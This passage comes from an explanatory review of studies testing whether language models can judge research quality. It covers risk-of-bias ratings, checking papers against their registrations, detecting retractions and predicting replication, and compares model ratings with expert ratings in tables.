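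| o3-mini | Title and abstract | 7.3% | 96.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini | Full text | 45.0% | 80.3% | 0.27 |
| BioLinkBERT | Title and abstract | 77.3% | 69.9% | 0.47 |

When given only abstracts, GPT-4o and o3-mini rejected nearly every paper. Abstracts often leave out how many people completed the study or whether the researchers planned their subgroup analyses. If the models treated missing information as a failure, one gap would be enough to reject a paper. When given the full text, GPT-4o made the opposite mistake and accepted 58% of the papers that the experts had rejected.

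BioLinkBERT's result shows that abstracts contain useful clues, although the model may have learned which kinds of paper the experts tend to accept instead of how to assess them. The test was unusually hard for BioLinkBERT because Zhou chose equal numbers of papers from each level of the model's confidence, so the sample included many low-confidence papers. BioLinkBERT was 73% accurate on this sample, compared with 88% on an earlier one.

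Two of GPT-4o's full-text assessments show the gap between finding facts and judging them. GPT-4o found that only eight people had completed a trial comparing vegetarian and meat diets in people with kidney disease, and it rejected the trial, as the experts did. It also rated a trial that taught mothers about safe sleeping positions for babies as meeting all nine criteria, but the experts had not classified that trial as rigorous.

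Another weakness of tests that use published papers is that a title or trial number may prompt a model to answer from memory instead of from the text in front of it, as Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. Memory evidently didn't make up for the missing full text when GPT-4o had only the titles and abstracts, but it may have helped models in other tests.

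### Can a model check a paper against its registration?

Readers can detect some problems only by comparing a paper with earlier documents. For example, researchers may have changed their main outcome after seeing the data. Kurate automates this comparison. It first collects the paper along with any registration, protocol, funding records and corrections it can find. Language models then extract the facts that need interpretation, and must link each one to a specific passage or mark it as unavailable. Kurate uses these facts to score the paper on eight dimensions and give it a grade from A to F. Finally, it includes the paper as evidence, excludes it, or flags it for a person to check.

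Vowels and Cummins illustrate this with SPRINT, a large trial of blood pressure targets, which received an A. Four of its eight scores were:

| Dimension | Registration | Published report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical power | Planned 9,250 participants | Randomized 9,361, with 88.7% power to detect a 20% effect | 1.00 |
| Preregistration | Submitted September 20, 2010, before the trial began on October 1 | Gives the same registration number | 1.00 |
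| Causal identification | Two treatment groups, with little detail on blinding | Random assignment, but unclear whether staff could foresee the next patient's group | 0.67 |
| Conflicts of interest and funding | Names a public sponsor | Names public funding, but refers readers to separate forms for the authors' interests | 0.75 |

With this layout, a reader can see the reason for each score and disagree with it. For instance, the 0.75 is based on where the authors put their disclosures, and moving them into the paper would not make the trial less biased.

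Kurate has graded 4,347 papers, mostly randomized trials. It gave 280 an A and excluded 2,287 from use as evidence. The excluded papers include 72 with an A, because a single serious problem can rule out a paper whatever its grade. Nobody has yet compared Kurate's scores, grades or exclusions with human judgments, so the good results on extraction don't show that its judgments are right.

The extraction test gives a reason to doubt Kurate's finding that 64.4% of papers had problems with statistical power. Kurate matched the experts on the justification of the sample size in only 17 of 30 results papers, so it may have missed power calculations in some of the trials it marked down. Its grades may also partly reflect how many documents are available. Only 4.3% of papers from before 2000 received a C or better, compared with 71.0% of those from 2020 onwards, and Vowels and Cummins acknowledge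 that better access to registrations and protocols may explain part of the rise.

### Does the rating change when the study does?

The comparisons so far don't show which features of a paper affected a model's rating. To find out, researchers need to change one feature and keep the rest the same. If they cut a trial's sample size from 2,000 patients to 20, a model should lower its rating for precision but not for design. If they replace random assignment with patients choosing their own treatment, the model should lower its rating for design.

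Such a test is hard to construct because some of the paper's other statistics have to change with the sample size. With a hundredth of the patients, the confidence interval should be about ten times as wide. If the researchers changed only the number of patients, the paper would contradict itself, and the model might lower its rating because of the contradiction instead of the small sample.

Some models have at least understood the basic statistics since 2023. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, a 2023 study of cognitive bias in models, used a puzzle about which of two hospitals, one larger than the other, records more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. With 15 births a day, it would have about 55 such days a year, while the larger hospital, with 45 births a day, would have about 25. ChatGPT-3.5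 and Bard chose the larger hospital, while GPT-4 answered correctly. The puzzle is famous, so GPT-4 may have seen the answer in training.

Pradhan and Goley come closer to the test described above, though their four conflicting sources were workplace messages instead of research papers. They changed only how one source described its work, then asked the models which source they would rely on most. The table shows how often each model chose the altered source when none of the others agreed with it:

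| What the source provided | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | 23% | 36% |
| An unsuitable method, without statistics | 37% | 32% |
| A suitable method, without statistics | 97% | 97% |
| A suitable method, with valid statistics | 99% | 100% |
| A suitable method, with impossible statistics | 84% | 98% |

Both models responded strongly to the method, and in the right direction. They responded much less to whether the reported statistics were possible. The last row has the same method and sample size as the row above, but its statistics could not have come from such a study.

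Part of the problem is that models miss some kinds of impossible numbers. When Pradhan and Goley showed six models the altered source by itself and asked for a statistical review, each model caught the impossibly narrow confidence interval at least 95% of the time, but none caught an impossibly small p-value more than 23% of the time. With this prompt, the models also criticized every valid claim, which makes even their successes less impressive.

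Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made similar changes to nearly 150 AI papers. In some versions, they presented a correlation as a cause or extended a conclusion beyond the results. In others, they weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. They had automatic reviewers, most of them based on language models, assess the original and altered papers. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews' scores, their tone or how much they discussed the soundness of the research.

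Some of the alterations were small, such as claiming that a method beat "all existing models" instead of the ones tested, and a reviewer might reasonably have had larger concerns. The alterations also left the papers' methods unchanged, so they don't test whether a reviewer would notice a worse design. But systems newer than those of 2025 have also given inflated ratings. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (August 2026) found that models acting as peer reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that they had not been given.

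## Can models judge the risk of bias in a clinical trial?

Researchers have tested models on risk of bias more than on any other grading task, partly because they can compare the models' ratings with those published in systematic reviews. The results range from agreement barely above chance to accuracy above 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up and scored the tests.

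Attempts to automate the task predate chatbots. In 2016, Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace described RobotReviewer, a simple statistical classifier that rated several domains of RoB 1, the predecessor of RoB 2, and picked out supporting text. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as drawing on 12,808 trials. Under RoB 1, raters judge each of seven domains directly as low, unclear or high risk, without RoB 2's factual questions and fixed rules.

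The first language-model studies reached opposite conclusions. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) reported accuracy above 84.5% for two models on 30 trials, using a modified version of RoB 1. That year, Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor used RoB 2 with few or no worked examples in the prompt and found F1 scores as low as 0.10 to 0.20. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

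### How closely do models match published ratings?

Later studies mostly gave a model the full text of published trials, but their instructions differed. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025) prompted the model one domain at a time with text from the official guidance. They never named RoB 2, to make the model less likely to recall published ratings. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt they had refined on six other trials.

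Two studies tested OpenAI's o3. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, compared it with three other chatbots and uploaded the trials' protocols where they could. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, let o3 search the web but told it to judge strictly by what the article reported. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, rewrote RoB 2's decision trees as logical rules for the smaller o3-mini-high.

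The table compares each model's overall rating of a trial with the rating in a published review. It includes the study by Rose and colleagues, who gave their model only the methods sections.

| Study | Model | Trials and tool | Same rating | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100, RoB 2 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75, RoB 1 | 51% | 0.22 |
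| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20, RoB 2 | 58% | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 50, RoB 2 | 36% | 0.14 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | o3 | 100, RoB 2 | – | 0.06 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 100, RoB 2 | – | 0.13 |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | 29, RoB 2 | 79%, then 86% | – |

The last row looks much better than the others partly because Lai and colleagues merged "some concerns" with "high risk", so confusing those two ratings did not count as an error.

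Accuracy also overstates a model's performance when most trials have the same rating. Across the five domains, Cochrane reviewers had rated 114 of Lai and colleagues' 145 items low risk. A program that always answered "low risk" would have been right 78.6% of the time, while o3-mini-high was right 73.1% of the time on its first run and 75.9% on its second. The published counts imply a kappa of about 0.3 for both runs, close to the values in the other studies.

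Two more results look weak when compared with always giving the same answer. In Rose and colleagues' sample, reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials high risk, so always answering "high" would have scored 71%, compared with GPT-4o's 51%. Huang, Lai and colleagues report 70% accuracy on another 20 trials, assessed for the effect of actually following the treatment. Reviewers had rated all 20 high risk, so always answering "high" would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's kappa was above zero, so it did have some ability, but neither accuracy figure is good evidence that a model can judge bias.

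RoB 2 seems harder for models than RoB 1. In Nyrhi and colleagues' study, the four models' kappas with published ratings were 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 and 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2, though the two sets contained different trials. Within RoB 1, agreement varies widely by domain. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used software to search for the best prompts and tested them on 100 trials. GPT-5 Nano's kappa was 0.60 for how researchers generated the random sequence, 0.30 for whether they concealed it, 0.11 for missing data and −0.04 for selective reporting.

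Good results with one prompt may not carry over to new trials. Li and colleagues reran the prompt from the successful 2024 study on their own sample of 100 trials, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's median accuracy across the domains was 49%. Some of the drop occurred because they converted every "probably yes" and "probably no" to "unclear" when scoring.

### Why are models often stricter than reviewers?

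When models disagree with human reviewers, they often give the more severe rating. In Gandhi and colleagues' sample, o3 rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with 12% in the published reviews. All four models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study also tended to give more severe ratings on RoB 2. The models still missed many of the trials that reviewers had rated high risk, with o3 identifying 55% of them and Gemini Flash 2.0 identifying only 5%.

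Missing details explain part of the disagreement. In one trial, staff assigned patients using "pre-labelled envelopes". The reviewers rated this low risk, but the model rated it "unclear" because the trial report didn't specify whether the envelopes were sealed, opaque and numbered. Li and colleagues agreed with the model. Other reviewers give experienced researchers the benefit of the doubt, as they sometimes should under RoB 2's guidance. A model can't do this if its prompt forbids inference, as o3's did.

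Models may also lack the documents that reviewers used. Nyrhi and colleagues found that chatbots correctly identified trials' registration numbers but failed to retrieve the public protocols, even when told to. For trials without a protocol, the researchers replaced o3's ratings of selective reporting with the reviewers' ratings, but o3's kappa for the overall rating stayed at about 0.05. Missing protocols were therefore not the main reason for its low agreement with the reviewers.

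Some strict ratings are plain mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a statement that a psychologist had generated the randomization list with a random-number function in Excel, then answered that there was no information about whether the sequence was random. In the study by Lai and colleagues, 55 of the 74 disagreements involved facts that o3-mini-high had extracted correctly but interpreted differently from the Cochrane authors, and the other 19 came from the extraction.

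When GPT-4o had only the methods sections, it erred in the other direction, rating 12 of the 53 high-risk trials as low risk. A methods section seldom includes the number of patients who later dropped out, so the text probably lacked some of the reasons for a high rating.

### Why is one domain so difficult?

Models usually have the most trouble with the domain covering deviations from the intended treatment. Gandhi and colleagues had three team members rate the same trials without seeing the published ratings, which allows a comparison by domain. The last column comes from Lai and colleagues, who ran o3-mini-high twice.

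| Domain | o3 and panel, kappa | Published reviews and panel, kappa | o3-mini-high with itself, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Deviations from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Selection of the result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | – |

The panel rated four trials high risk for deviations from intended interventions, and o3 gave that rating to three other trials. In a separate set of trials, o3-mini-high flagged only three of the seven that concerned the Cochrane reviewers.

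The domain is difficult partly because it covers two questions. Reviewers may want to know the effect of assigning people to a treatment, or the effect on people who follow it. Dropout from treatment that is harmless for the first question can be a serious problem for the second.

When assessing the effect of assignment, the rater must also decide why patients departed from the plan. If a patient stops taking a drug because of side effects, this usually doesn't count against the trial, because it would happen in ordinary care too. If a patient feels unlucky to be in the control group and seeks the treatment elsewhere, the departure does count, because the trial caused it. Reports often describe a departure without giving the reason, so the rater has to infer it from knowledge of the disease and its usual care.

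Finally, the rater must judge whether the departures affected the outcome, whether they were balanced between the groups, and whether the researchers analyzed patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Four of the domain's seven questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones, so one early mistake can change the rest.

People also struggle with this domain. Their kappa was 0.04 in the main reliability study of RoB 2, so when a model disagrees with a published rating, it is hard to tell whether the model has made an error or the rating was arbitrary. In some studies, models did worst on a different domain. Claude 2's lowest kappa, 0.10, was for selective reporting, and o3-mini-high's lowest accuracy, 62%, was for randomization, where it flagged 9 of the 22 trials that the Cochrane authors had rated low risk.

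### Do models give the same rating twice?

A model's rating can change when a user asks again. On a second run, GPT-4o changed its overall rating for about a quarter of the 75 trials in Rose and colleagues' study (kappa 0.62). Repeat-run kappas for the four models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 on RoB 1 and from 0.34 to 0.52 on RoB 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated an average of 85.2% of its answers across factual questions and ratings, but fewer than 70% of its overall ratings for the effect of assignment.

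A model can rate trials consistently without rating them accurately. Grok 3 had the highest repeat-run kappa on RoB 1 (0.71), but its kappa with the reviewers was 0.28. A model that applies the same wrong rule every time will get a high repeat-run kappa. Inconsistency is more informative, because when a rating changes between identical requests, at least one of the ratings is wrong. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues ran Claude 2 three times and used the most common rating, but its agreement with reviewers remained low.

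### What about studies without randomization?

There is far less evidence for ROBINS-I, the tool for non-randomized studies of interventions. Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on it in a case study, and Gandhi and colleagues report that the model agreed with human raters 61% of the time. Without a kappa or the distribution of ratings, that figure could reflect useful judgment or mostly result from one rating being very common.

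Simpler scales again give better results. Xia and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and two Chinese models assess cohort studies on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist with explicit criteria. Li and colleagues put the models' accuracy at 80.8% to 83.3%. This success may not transfer to ROBINS-I, which requires a harder judgment about confounding, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain the result.

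### Do models now match ordinary reviewers?

Since reviewers often disagree with each other, low agreement with published ratings doesn't prove that a model is worse than a person. Nyrhi and colleagues point out that the RoB 2 kappas in their study are close to the 0.15 to 0.20 they consider typical of trained reviewers.

Disagreement among the experts can't fully explain the models' kappas of 0.06 to 0.13. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, a rater who made no errors would still reach a kappa of about 0.40 with experts who disagree that much.

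Gandhi and colleagues made a more informative comparison, testing people and a model on the same trials. The published reviews gave the same overall rating as the panel for 54% of trials, and o3 did for 46%. With only 50 trials, this gap could be due to chance, and o3 agreed with the panel slightly better than the reviews did in three of the five domains. But o3's errors were more serious, because it wrongly flagged 12 of the 39 trials that the panel did not rate high risk, while the reviews wrongly flagged one. The reviews and o3 each caught 5 of the 11 trials that the panel did rate high risk.

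Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for a model in *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they used simple prompts to have GPT-5 Pro repeat each step of five systematic reviews from their own group. The model rated risk of bias with 83% accuracy (95% interval 79% to 86%) and outperformed the human reviewers.

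The reference standard for this step was a "GPT-human hybrid", which combined answers from both. A hybrid makes it possible for GPT to outscore the original reviewers, which it could never do if their ratings were the answer key, but it isn't independent of either of them. Suppose that the reviewers and GPT agree on 70 of 100 items, and that the researchers accept those 70 ratings and settle the other 30 themselves. If they side with GPT on 13, with the reviewers on 10 and with neither on 7, GPT scores 83% and the reviewers score 80%. If four of the disputes settled in GPT's favor had gone to the reviewers instead, the reviewers would have scored 84% and GPT 79%.

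The 70 shared answers would also count as correct even if both sides had made the same mistake, which would inflate both scores. If the people settling disputes read GPT's explanation, a fluent but wrong argument could persuade them.

Results from the study's other steps are another reason for caution. GPT-5 Pro outperformed people only in data extraction and risk of bias, the two steps scored against a hybrid answer key. In the steps scored against the original reviewers' data, it was roughly comparable to people or worse, and it found only 46% of the relevant studies when screening full articles. The tasks also differed, so the difference in answer keys may not explain the pattern. Experts who had seen neither set of ratings could test whether the advantage is real.

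### Do models reach the right rating by the wrong route?

Huang, Tang and colleagues tried to measure both whether models follow RoB 2's reasoning and whether they reach the right rating. Their benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, appeared in September 2026 and covers 860 trials and ten models. Its RoB 2 part has 626 assessments from 201 trials. For each assessment, the model answers 22 factual questions, rates the five domains and then gives an overall rating.

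A program then checks whether these outputs are consistent with one another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored as follows:

| What the program checks | Single checks passed | Assessments with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model skips a conditional question exactly when its earlier answers require it | 98.88% | 88.99% |
| Each domain rating follows from the model's own answers | 87.61% | 46.75% |
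| The overall rating follows from the domain ratings | 99.64% | 99.64% |
| All of these | – | 45.13% |

The 98.88% figure is for individual conditional questions and the 45.13% figure is for whole assessments, which helps explain the fall. Each assessment has ten conditional questions, and if inconsistencies were independent, all ten would be consistent in about 89% of assessments (0.9888¹⁰). The five domain ratings must all be consistent too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was consistent in 88% to 99% of cases in four of the domains, but in only 58% for deviations from the intended treatment. Again assuming independence, all five ratings would be consistent in about 47% of assessments, or about 81% if that one domain were perfectly consistent.

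Some of the ratings that the benchmark marks wrong may be correct. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew who was receiving which treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain low risk, but the benchmark's answer was "some concerns". RoB 2's published rules appear to give low risk for those answers, because in this domain knowing the treatment matters only if it leads to deviations. In another example, the model rated four domains "some concerns" and the whole trial "high risk". The benchmark counts this as an error, although under RoB 2, several concerns can add up to a high rating.

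A model that misread every trial could still pass these checks, because they test whether its answers are consistent, not whether they are true. Agreement with experts is measured separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 67.9% of the experts' published domain ratings, and the match rose to 70.8% when a program applied the benchmark's rules to the model's answers.

The two measures can diverge widely. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was consistent from start to finish in only 1.3% of assessments, compared with 29.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the ratings derived from their answers matched the experts' almost equally often, in 66.6% of cases for Llama and 66.2% for Claude. Llama's own domain ratings matched the experts' in only 46.4% of cases.

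Huang, Tang and colleagues conclude that strong models often get the right rating for the wrong reasons. They report that in 635 of 2,769 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a domain correctly although its own answers led to a wrong rating. This count conflicts with their other results. The model's direct ratings matched the ratings derived from its answers in 87.61% of cases, so the two differed in only about 343. The derived ratings were also correct in about 80 more cases than the direct ones. If those figures are right, at most about 130 direct ratings, or 5%, can have been correct when the derived rating was wrong.

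The second part of the benchmark also checks whether models reach their ratings for the wrong reasons, using RoB 1 ratings for which experts had marked the sentences that justified them. The model picks its own supporting sentences, and the overlap is the number that both the model and the experts chose, divided by the number that either chose. The benchmark classes a correct rating with an overlap below 0.8 as a "blind guess". Such guesses made up 32% to 48% of all answers, depending on the model.

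But 0.8 is a strict threshold. If the expert marked one sentence and the model chose that sentence plus another relevant one, the overlap is only 0.5. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses falls from 46.3% to 3.1% when the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.1, so nearly all of its "blind" answers included at least one of the experts' sentences.

The opposite failure has better support. When models chose almost the same sentences as the experts, they still gave a different rating in 19% to 40% of cases. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the experts both picked the sentence stating that a diabetes trial was not blinded, but the model rated the risk of bias high. The experts rated it low, perhaps because the trial measured cells in the blood, which patients' expectations can hardly change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar gap on RoB 2, agreeing with Huang, Lai and colleagues' reviewers on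 83.2% of the factual questions but only 65% of the overall ratings for the effect of assignment.

These results are consistent with a model that reads trials fairly well but doesn't reliably turn what it reads into a rating. They don't establish that most of its correct ratings are luck. The newest models compared were GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show whether the leading models of December 2026 have the same weakness.

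## Can models tell whether a source was peer reviewed, retracted or replicated?

A model could read a trial report perfectly and still miss the most important fact about it, such as that the journal retracted it (formally withdrew it) years after publication, or that another team repeated the study and found no effect. Even peer review leaves few traces in a paper's text. A model can know these things only if it remembers them from training or looks them up.

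### Do models remember retractions?

Training data often include retracted papers without mentioning that they were retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. It found about 12,200, or one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Models also learn from news sites and encyclopedias, so they should have a better chance of identifying famous retractions.

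In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini in September 2024 on the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or unresolved concerns. The model wrote 30 reports on the quality of each paper, and none of the 6,510 mentioned a retraction. The researchers also mistakenly submitted two papers with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. The model gave these average scores of 1.01 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 4, so it could evidently use the information when the input included it.

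A model might be able to identify a retraction but not mention it in a quality report, so Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three downloadable models without web access directly whether 161 of the same papers had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three missed the same 125 retractions. The models often answered that the text provided didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were checking the abstract instead of drawing on their training. Their correct answers usually included wrong details. For example, Gemma 3 correctly said that *Nature* had retracted a famous paper on superconductivity but attributed the retraction to fabricated data, which the journal didn't allege in its notice.

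Given the titles and abstracts of papers in good standing, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of about 48,800 answers. But retractions are rare too. If journals have retracted 2 in every 1,000 papers, roughly the rate that *Dead Science Walking* (2026) implies for broad literature searches, a set of 100,000 papers would include 200 retracted ones. These models would recognize about 30 of them and wrongly report about 57 other papers as retracted. So when the models said from memory that a paper had been retracted, they would be wrong more often than right, even if they knew ordinary retractions as well as famous ones.

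Models can't make up for this by spotting the flaws that lead to retraction, because they report errors in most ordinary papers too. Thelwall also asked models whether the full text of ordinary published papers contained "clear errors" in the methods. Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers from every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%.

Retracted findings can also appear in answers that cite nothing. Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini ten times about each of 61 claims from retracted papers. The model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in 66% of its answers. One claim it endorsed, about the earliest known species of cheetah, came from a paper that was based on a forged fossil and retracted in 2012. The model was more careful about health, and all five claims that it doubted every time were on health topics. A claim can be true even when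 the paper behind it was unsound, so the 66% isn't an error rate.

### What does looking it up change?

A paper's retraction status is easy to look up. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* checked 397 retracted papers in OpenAlex, a free index of research, and found 392 of them marked as retracted. All of these retractions were at least two years old, so the index may be less reliable for recent ones.

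But a tool that searches the literature doesn't necessarily check this record. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. The tools included SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research.

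| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers cited without a warning in the overview or list |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last column may overstate how well some tools did, because a tool that never found the paper got the same credit as one that found it and left it out. In another respect the scoring was strict, because a summary that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because they relied on databases that don't regularly import new retractions.

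The change in Consensus's results fits that explanation. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an excerpt on the blog beSpacific. Consensus cited 18 of them, ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, the Retraction Watch database and other sources. In a repeat test that August, it cited five. The company may have made other changes too, but the drop is the best available sign of how much a lookup can help.

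A much smaller test by the librarian Tay suggests the same. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that the search tool Undermind mentioned a retraction when the title supplied by its database included the word "RETRACTED", and missed one when the title didn't. The deep research agents from OpenAI and Google, which search the open web, did well in both of Tay's trials.

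A lookup shows a paper's status, but the reader still has to know what that status means. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism or for publishing the same work twice, neither of which makes the findings false. Labenbacher and colleagues' test of 15 papers included the 2013 report of a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal retracted the report in 2018 and published a corrected analysis with similar conclusions, so the best answer would cite the corrected version and explain what happened to the original.

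*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score that penalizes only the harmful kind of citation:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

An answer scores 0.95 if it cites 20 papers in support and one is retracted but not flagged. A system that never checks could still average about 0.998 on ordinary questions because so few papers are retracted. The score is therefore informative mainly on topics that are disputed or have a history of fraud. Stem cells may be one such topic. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on the subject in their answers.

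### Preprints and predatory journals

It is much less clear how well models distinguish preprints from reviewed articles, or whether they recognize predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and publish with little or no real review. Thelwall's 2026 study lists unreviewed papers and predatory journals as concerns about training data but does not test either.

Preprints should be the easier problem. Crossref, which registers identifiers for most journal articles, lists preprints as a separate type of document and can link each one to its later journal version. A model could get most cases right by consulting this record, although some links are missing. If it relies on memory instead, it may have trained on both versions without learning which was which. A fair test would need both preprints and peer-reviewed papers, because a model could pass a preprint-only test by always answering "not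 reviewed". It should also include preprints that a journal later published, since calling those unreviewed is also a mistake.

No official record establishes which journals are predatory. The best-known list, by the librarian Jeffrey Beall, went offline in 2017, and other lists use different criteria. A model could score well by repeating an old list, so a good test would include journals founded after the model was trained. Even a correct answer about a journal wouldn't show whether a particular study is sound, because predatory journals can publish sound studies.

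### Can models predict whether a study will replicate?

Nobody has tried to replicate most studies, so there is usually no result to look up, and a model can only predict what a replication would find. Researchers can score such predictions against real replications if the model hasn't already seen the results.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and three small open models to simulate the participants in 14 behavioral studies that other teams had already repeated, nine of them successfully. They then checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best F1 score was 77%, from Mistral 7B. If that score treats a successful replication as the thing to detect, a program that always predicted success would have scored 78%. The training data may also have included reports of the original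 experiments or the replications, so the simulated answers could reflect memory.

The best way to prevent such a leak is to collect predictions before anyone publishes the outcomes. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes a public competition in which the nonprofit Center for Open Science did this. Teams received claims from social and behavioral science along with key statistics, such as the p-value, and gave each claim a probability of replicating. The replications came from SCORE, a large US government program whose results were unpublished at the time. Those results are now public, so the same claims are no longer a clean test for models that were trained on later text or can search the web.

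The competition used the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the study replicates and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the study replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The gap in the last column is between the fifth of forecasts most confident of replication and the fifth least confident.

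| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Actual replication rates, most and least confident fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% and 29% |

Between the first two rounds, the teams received the first round's outcomes as extra training data. In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the Center said automated methods should consistently score below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* attributes part of the later decline to poor calibration. Just over half the claims in the earlier rounds had replicated, compared with 46% in the third, and the teams' most confident forecasts were too high. The third round was also small and drew on a different project, about health behavior. Teams could use any automated method, so the results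 don't isolate what language models contribute.

People have done better, though by less than it first appears. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center's summary of SCORE, reports that two groups of human forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time. One group discussed the claims and the other traded in prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. Each figure comes from the group's best-performing measure, so both are probably somewhat generous. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports a median accuracy of 63% for the automated forecasts in the competition's second round, and places the top systems level with or ahead of earlier attempts, depending on the comparison.

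SCORE's own three automated systems did worse. They partly reproduced the pattern of the experts' judgments but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that didn't (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026, *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*). The results from the program's human forecasters show that a paper contains some usable clues, so chance in the replications can't fully explain these failures.

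Many of those clues may be simple statistics. If a study reports p = 0.05 and its estimate of the effect is exactly right, a repeat of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching p < 0.05. At p = 0.005, the chance is 80%. The real chances are lower because published estimates of effects tend to be too large. In SCORE, the typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the replications and 0.25 in the original papers.

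*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared how well a statistical measure called predictive power and prediction markets forecast replication in 70 studies. Predictive power had a Brier score of 0.216 and the experts' bets scored 0.220, so the two did about equally well. Neither was far below 0.25, the score from giving every study a 50% chance of replicating. To show that reading the whole paper adds anything, a language model therefore needs to beat this quick calculation as well as the 50% baseline.

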